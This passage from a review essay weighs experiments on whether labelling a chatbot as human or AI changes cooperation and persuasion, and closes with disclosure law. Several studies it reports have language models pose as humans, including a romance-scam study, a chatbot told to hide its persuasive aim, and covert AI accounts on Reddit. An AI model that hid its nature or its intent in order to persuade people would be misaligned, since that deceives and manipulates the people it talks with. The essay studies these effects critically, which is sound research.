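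The difference in cooperation came mainly from the 15 men, who cooperated in 58.4% of rounds with the supposed human and 42.4% with the supposed rule-based program. The women cooperated more with the supposed rule-based program than with the language model. Fifteen men are too few to establish a sex difference, and the overall effect of the label was only just significant (p = .04). The study is most useful as a sign that the gap of roughly six or seven points that Dvorak and colleagues found does not depend entirely on asking people for two decisions at once.

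### Partners that can negotiate

Language models, unlike the 2019 algorithm, can talk before they play. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversation closes the gap. Their 1,152 participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged two rounds of messages before every choice. In the main part of the experiment, participants knew whether their partners were people or machines.

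The researchers gave the machines one of three personas. Selfish agents cared only about their own points, and cooperative agents tried to help the human player. Fair agents balanced their own interest against the common interest, slightly favoring their own. People cooperated much less with selfish agents than with other humans, by almost one standard deviation. They also cooperated less with the cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, although those agents kept every promise. With fair agents, the difference was 0.11 standard deviations and not significant (p = .3).

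The evidence for equal cooperation is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggested when they concluded that fair agents had overcome people's reluctance to cooperate with machines. If the participants were divided evenly among the four kinds of partner, with and without labels, each group had 144 people. The 90% confidence interval around the difference in cooperation would then extend to about 0.3 standard deviations, twice the limit that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr allowed in their equivalence test.

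Players reached more agreements to cooperate with fair agents than with other humans, but they broke their agreements with agents more often. The agents seem to have made up for this by negotiating more deals. So an openly labelled machine may have obtained about as much cooperation as a human while people still treated a promise to it as less binding. Shi and colleagues found the reverse, with people who thought Jessie was human breaking more promises. The likely reason is that Jessie's participants could promise money to look generous, whereas players in the game promised in order to get something in return.

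The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the label, because the agents wrote different messages from the humans and played differently. For example, cooperative agents had a poor result, but people may exploit any partner who always cooperates, and no group played with a human who did. Wang and colleagues repeated the games without telling people what their partners were, and the key results did not change. That suggests the agents' behaviour mattered more than the label, but people could still guess from the messages what their partners were.

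After the games, participants rated fair agents as more trustworthy, likeable and cooperative than human partners, by about one standard deviation or more, but still as less capable of feeling. In conversations about feelings, people often preferred a partner they believed was human. In these games, however, participants could see that their human partners had broken promises, so a machine that usually kept its promises could earn a better reputation.

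### What has changed since the first experiments

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues collected their data between December 2017 and January 2018. In 2020, the chatbot Jessie could only reuse prepared sentences, and 81% of the people who talked to it described themselves as light users of bots. Chatbots' skill has changed most since then. In 2026, researchers found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, whereas Jessie had persuaded fewer people to donate than amateurs had.

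Machines can also be more persuasive than people when both are believed to be human. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, 22 participants chatted with a human operator and a language model, both presented as people. They trusted the model more and were more likely to comply with its request. Few identified it as a machine during the conversations, though 20 of the 22 did so correctly after learning that one partner had been a machine. Since both partners were presented as human, the model's advantage must have come from what it wrote and how it behaved.

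The effect of an honest label has changed less. It was about ten points in the 2017 and 2018 games, and about seven in the prisoner's dilemma that Dvorak and colleagues ran with ChatGPT. The games differ too much to show whether the effect is shrinking, but it has clearly not disappeared.

Experience with AI has not reliably removed this effect either. Luo and colleagues found a smaller effect among customers who had used AI, but Dvorak and colleagues found that people who had used ChatGPT before lost about as much by playing with it as people who had not. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, 23 of the 30 participants used language models almost every day and still cooperated less with a language model. If people are learning scripts for machines, as Gambino and colleagues argue, those scripts may include the idea that it is acceptable to exploit a machine.

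How people respond to an AI partner may also depend on where they live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, who each played a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma once. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants cooperated with both at similar rates. Most of the other experiments on requests and cooperation were each run in a single country, so the effects they found from labelling a partner as a chatbot might not appear elsewhere.

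## Changing opinions when the partner is labelled human or AI

Changing an opinion only requires accepting a reason, not giving up money or revealing a secret, and a good reason is equally good whether a person or a program gives it. So if the belief-independence claim holds for any kind of conversation, it should hold for arguments about facts and policies. Several research teams have tested this by having one AI argue for the same position under different labels.

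### One persuader under two labels

Boissin and colleagues had reasons to expect a difference in either direction. People might resist an AI less because it belongs to no political party and because admitting a mistake to it is less embarrassing than admitting one to a person. But they might take a human expert more seriously.

The researchers asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject. The final sample had 506 people with a conspiracy theory and 449 with another unfounded belief, such as a pseudoscientific claim. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. It was presented as either an AI tool or an "expert", and it wrote in either a neutral or a humanlike tone.

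On a 100-point scale, people's confidence in the belief they had described fell by about 10 points if it was a conspiracy theory and 5 points if it was another kind of belief. The drop was significant under both labels and in both tones, and neither the label nor the tone significantly changed its size. Boissin and colleagues concluded that the facts persuaded people, and that a human expert who could assemble the same facts would be equally persuasive.

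The experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label. The published confidence interval for the difference between conspiracy theories and other beliefs extends about 2.4 points either way. If the labels divided the sample about as evenly as the two kinds of belief did, the interval for the label is about as wide, so the test could have missed an effect of two or three points. The label was also weak, since only 45% of the people who saw "expert" clearly described a human afterwards.

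*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the label more precisely. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade Americans that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. It introduced itself to 1,272 people as Claude, an AI assistant, and to 1,250 people as Nicole, a teacher from El Paso, Texas.

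People who talked to the chatbot were 0.363 points more supportive afterwards, on a five-point scale, than people who watched an unrelated video. Five weeks later, the difference was 0.206 points. Presenting the chatbot as human changed its effect by 0.00 points immediately (standard error 0.033) and by 0.018 points after five weeks (standard error 0.038). The 90% confidence interval for the immediate result runs from −0.054 to 0.054, so the label probably changed the chatbot's effect by no more than about 15%. The later result is less precise, with an interval that reaches 0.08 points, or about two-fifths of the remaining effect.

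Nicole differed from Claude in more than the label. She had a job and a home town, and wrote a median of 233 words per conversation compared with Claude's 286. If longer conversations persuade people more, the equal results could hide a small advantage for the supposed human. Some participants may also have doubted that they were talking to a teacher. In the published instructions, Nicole's greeting follows the words "AI Assistant:". This is probably only a marker for the software, but the disguise would have failed if participants saw it.

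In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans each read a message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. An AI wrote every message, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They attributed the message to an "expert AI model" or a human "policy expert", or did not name a source. Most people believed the label they saw (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human label).

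The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger). About nine in ten people believed each label, so this is good evidence that beliefs about the author had at most a modest effect. But these people only read messages. Nobody asked them a question or answered their objections, so they had little reason to follow a social script.

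Gallegos and colleagues also repeated the analysis without people who doubted the label they were given, and the human label's advantage grew to 1.82 points (p = .063). This excluded 57 people from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group. Excluding doubters can bias the comparison, so the full-sample result is more trustworthy.

Older people responded worse to the AI label than to the human one, by about three points. The researchers examined five characteristics, including age, and this result remained significant after they corrected for testing all five (p = .044).

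Researchers disagree about what one other experiment found. *Artificial Influence?* studied 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. Boissin and colleagues cite it as showing that AI-written messages persuaded people more when a human expert seemed to have written them, but Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that labels have little effect. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?* describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which people talked to ChatGPT believing it was a human expert, a layperson or ChatGPT. The conversations made people less certain of their beliefs, and this did not seem to depend on the credibility of any one source. A small advantage for the human expert would fit all three accounts.

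According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. It found that AI and human communicators did not differ in their effects on attitudes or behaviour, but AI had less influence on what people said they intended to do.

### A topic on which the human label helped

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when it was labelled as AI. They had expected the label to make it more persuasive, because they thought people would feel less pressured by a machine, worry less about losing face in front of it, and consider it more neutral.

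Researchers recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine and asked them to describe a conspiracy theory about the pandemic that they believed. Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against it for three rounds. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, while others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. In both groups, a second copy of the model rewrote the replies in a humanlike style.

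Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7 points on a 100-point scale when the partner was labelled AI and by 13 points when the partner was labelled human, a difference of 5.9 points. The drop did not depend on which of the three human roles people had been given. Confidence hardly changed in a control group that talked to a chatbot about the fire service.

The table compares this result with those of Chen and Gallegos. For each, it shows the human label's advantage divided by the average change in opinion that the AI's arguments produced, so the results are on a common scale.

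| Experiment | Human label's advantage as a share of the average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, immediately | 0% | −18% to 18% |
| Chen and colleagues, after five weeks | 9% | −27% to 45% |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 11% | −8% to 30% |
| Ballot and colleagues | 54% | 24% to 85% |

Part of the larger difference may come from how Ballot and colleagues chose their sample. They dropped 87 people who doubted that their partner was human and recruited others to replace them. The published statistics imply that about 182 people remained in the human group, so the researchers dropped roughly a third of those who had seen the human label. They did not drop anyone from the AI group for doubting that their partner was an AI.

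If the 87 doubters lost as much confidence as the people in the AI group, including them would reduce the human label's advantage from 5.9 points to about 4.0. If they did not change their minds at all, the advantage would be about 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. The doubters resembled the other participants in age, education and initial belief. But people who are quick to doubt a partner may also be slow to accept the partner's arguments, and Ballot and colleagues acknowledged that they might have kept the most gullible participants.

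The human label also came with a cover story. For example, some people read that the conversation would help train journalists to discuss complicated topics. They may have been more generous to a trainee than to an ordinary stranger. The researchers also delayed some of the supposed human's responses to make the label more convincing.

If the effect is real, people's distrust of the AI probably explains it. People rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human by about half a standard deviation. They also felt that the AI threatened their freedom and self-image slightly more than the supposed human did. Those who considered their partner neutral changed their minds more. However, they rated its neutrality after the conversation, so they may have seen it as neutral because it had persuaded them.

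Ballot and colleagues suggested that their result differed from Boissin's because health matters more to people, and because people had become warier of AI by the time of their study. The difference may also have arisen because many people in Boissin's "expert" group doubted the label. With that much doubt, an advantage of 5.9 points would have shrunk to about 2.7, which could have been too small for that experiment to detect. Doubt cannot explain the small difference that Gallegos and colleagues found, because nearly everyone in their study believed the labels.

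### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether knowing a chatbot's purpose matters more than knowing that it is an AI. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults each talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The researchers introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign that supported the policy, and the chatbot argued for it with facts and evidence. One group saw no label. A second group saw a card stating that the partner was an AI, followed by a banner that stayed on the screen throughout the chat. A third group saw the same card with an added warning, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion," and the chatbot's instructions, including one not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone.

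| What people saw | Average move towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 |

An equivalence test confirmed that the AI label alone had little or no effect. This result applies only to the label, not to people's beliefs about their partner, because 98–99% of every group recognised the chatbot as an AI anyway. Also disclosing the chatbot's intent and instructions reduced the chatbot's effect by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone. The chatbot had no information about which card people had seen, so it could not adjust its arguments.

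To explain the effect of disclosing intent, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr drew on persuasion knowledge, a concept Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced in 1994 for what people know about why and how others try to influence them. A shopper who learns that a salesperson earns a commission may treat a recommendation as a sales tactic and look for its weaknesses. According to this theory, a disclosure makes people more critical if it reveals a motive they had not noticed. It would have little effect if the motive was already obvious or if the disclosure, like an AI label, did not mention a motive.

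The other measurements fit this explanation. Disclosing the chatbot's intent raised people's awareness of the persuasion attempt by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, while the AI label alone did not significantly change it. People who knew the chatbot's purpose argued against it more in their heads, found it more manipulative and felt less warmly towards it, but they were not significantly angrier. In the chat, 15.5% of them argued back with phrases such as "not convinced", compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the AI label.

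Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured these reactions after measuring opinions, so they could not confirm that persuasion knowledge caused the smaller change. They also disclosed the chatbot's aim together with its method and its instruction to hide that aim. Learning about the concealment may have put people off more than learning about the aim did.

The experiment had no human persuader for comparison. A human canvasser would probably lose influence too if people read that the campaign had told the canvasser to persuade them and hide the attempt. If so, people were applying an ordinary rule about persuaders to a machine, as the social-rules claim predicts. An experimenter could test whether people apply the rule equally strongly to humans and machines by disclosing the same instructions for a partner labelled human and one labelled AI.

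A chatbot can also lose influence if people think it takes sides. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the stronger of two treatments lowered people's ratings of the model's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations. It also made them less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. People can be open to persuasion by AI in general and still discount a particular AI they think is biased.

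### AI persuaders against human persuaders

Other researchers have compared AI with real people without telling participants which they were talking to. Salvi and colleagues had participants debate GPT-4 or a human, arguing an assigned side of a topic such as school uniforms. Participants recognised GPT-4 as an AI in about three out of four debates, but they also mistook human opponents for AI about half the time. The share who believed they were facing an AI was therefore only about 27 percentage points higher with GPT-4 than with a human.

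The comparison between GPT-4 and human debaters therefore depends more on what each wrote than on whether people believed their opponent was human or AI. GPT-4 used more analytical language, while the humans told more stories and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponents.

In Salvi and colleagues' study, people who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of agreeing more with that opponent afterwards (95% confidence interval 3% to 83%), though this is only a correlation. When the researchers took these beliefs into account, the odds advantage of GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent fell only from 81% to 70%, so the writing probably explains most of that advantage.

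In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a real teacher. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the policies they expected to argue best. The debaters spent about eight paid hours on research and earned bonuses for persuading people. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

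AI was also more persuasive than professional canvassers, by 5.9 points, and ordinary people, by 8.2 points. No individual human was more persuasive than AI on average, once the researchers allowed for chance.

In a separate experiment, either AI or professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large. (An earlier version of the paper reported that it was nearly three times as large.) The fundraisers' company had raised money for the charity for seven years.

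These results do not refute the belief-independence claim, because the AI and the humans sent very different messages. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while the humans wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Even if the partner's identity made no difference, we would expect the partner who wrote more to be more persuasive.

The results do not support the claim either, because Hackenburg and colleagues neither told people what their partner was nor asked them what they thought it was. Perhaps most people recognised the AI and resisted it a little, but its messages were good enough to make up for this. They may instead have recognised it and trusted it more, or not cared. The AI could have been more persuasive in any of these cases.

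In one part of the research, the researchers did make the partners more alike by limiting an AI to about the same reply length and speed as the debaters. They also gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The difference in persuasiveness between the limited AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

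The limits made the AI seem more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, but also made it 4.2 points less persuasive. The unlimited AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the limited one. Across humans and AI, groups of persuaders who made more claims were generally more persuasive. If seeming human helps an AI persuade people, the benefit was too small to make up for the lost information.

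Most of the change wore off. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human partners had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

### Do arguments work whoever makes them?

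One possible explanation for the mixed evidence is that arguments persuade people no matter who makes them, while personal appeals work only when the speaker is human. Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggested that their messages might have stayed persuasive despite the AI label because they were logical and relied on evidence, and that the label could reduce persuasion more if an AI made humanlike personal appeals.

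People found the same sympathetic reply more empathic when they thought a human had written it, especially if the reply expressed shared feelings. *AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) compared evidence-based and authority-based corrections of misinformation and found that AI lost credibility when it appealed to authority. An appeal to authority depends more on trust in the speaker than evidence does, because people can judge the evidence itself.

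Images may work in a similar way. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images lowered people's belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded the event, so a label revealing that an image is artificial gives people a good reason to disregard it. By contrast, a label on an argument about tuition fees does not make the argument less valid.

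Other findings do not fit. Ballot's chatbot argued against people's beliefs much as Boissin's did, but people responded differently to the human and AI labels. The chatbot that Chen and Kalla studied was instructed to make personal appeals by showing compassion, naming people's emotions and making itself vulnerable. Nicole could claim experience as a teacher, which an honest AI could not, yet she was no more persuasive than Claude. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that personal appeals need a human, because the instructions also supplied arguments and facts, which may account for most of the persuasion.

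Stories did not give human persuaders a clear advantage either. In 71% of Hackenburg's conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, shared values, or questions and listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts. In the donation experiment, participants rated AI as more empathetic than the fundraisers. However, the persuaders chose their own strategies and participants did not see labels, so these results do not show how a story would work if people knew an AI had told it.

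The distinction between arguments and personal appeals also leaves out how much people take factual arguments on trust. Few people can check 37 claims during a chat. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

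A better explanation may be that the label matters when it changes how much people trust the speaker on the topic. On little-discussed policies, people may trust an AI about as much as they would an unknown expert. People who suspect that the authorities lied about COVID-19 may trust an AI less than they trust a student or a trainee social worker, and so would give more weight to the same facts when they think a human is presenting them. On this view, sympathy is a special case, because even when an AI is honest about the facts, people still doubt that it has the feelings it expresses.

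This explanation came after the results, so it still needs to be tested. An experimenter could measure how much people trust AI and human strangers on several topics, then randomly assign each person a topic and a label. The same chatbot would argue with either facts or a personal story. If trust explains the label's effect, facts should also be less persuasive under the AI label on topics where people trust AI less. If only personal appeals depend on the speaker, the label should affect the stories but not the facts, whatever the topic.

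### What disclosure laws can achieve

California's bot law, in force since 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide chatbots to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. Both laws can protect people from deception, but the experiments suggest that an AI label will often do little to protect them from persuasion, particularly when they have already recognised the AI. A label is more informative for people who would otherwise assume they were dealing with a human, such as the Reddit users who debated covert AI accounts. It can also have a large effect, as when customers bought far less from a voice chatbot that identified itself at the start of a sales call. If lawmakers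 want people to be more critical of a persuasive chatbot, they could also require it to disclose its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to European rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors. They argue that auditors should be able to check the disclosure, because it helps only if it is true. Disclosure may also put honest campaigns at a disadvantage, because people who learned of the chatbot's instructions thought worse of the campaign behind it and supported stronger penalties against that campaign.
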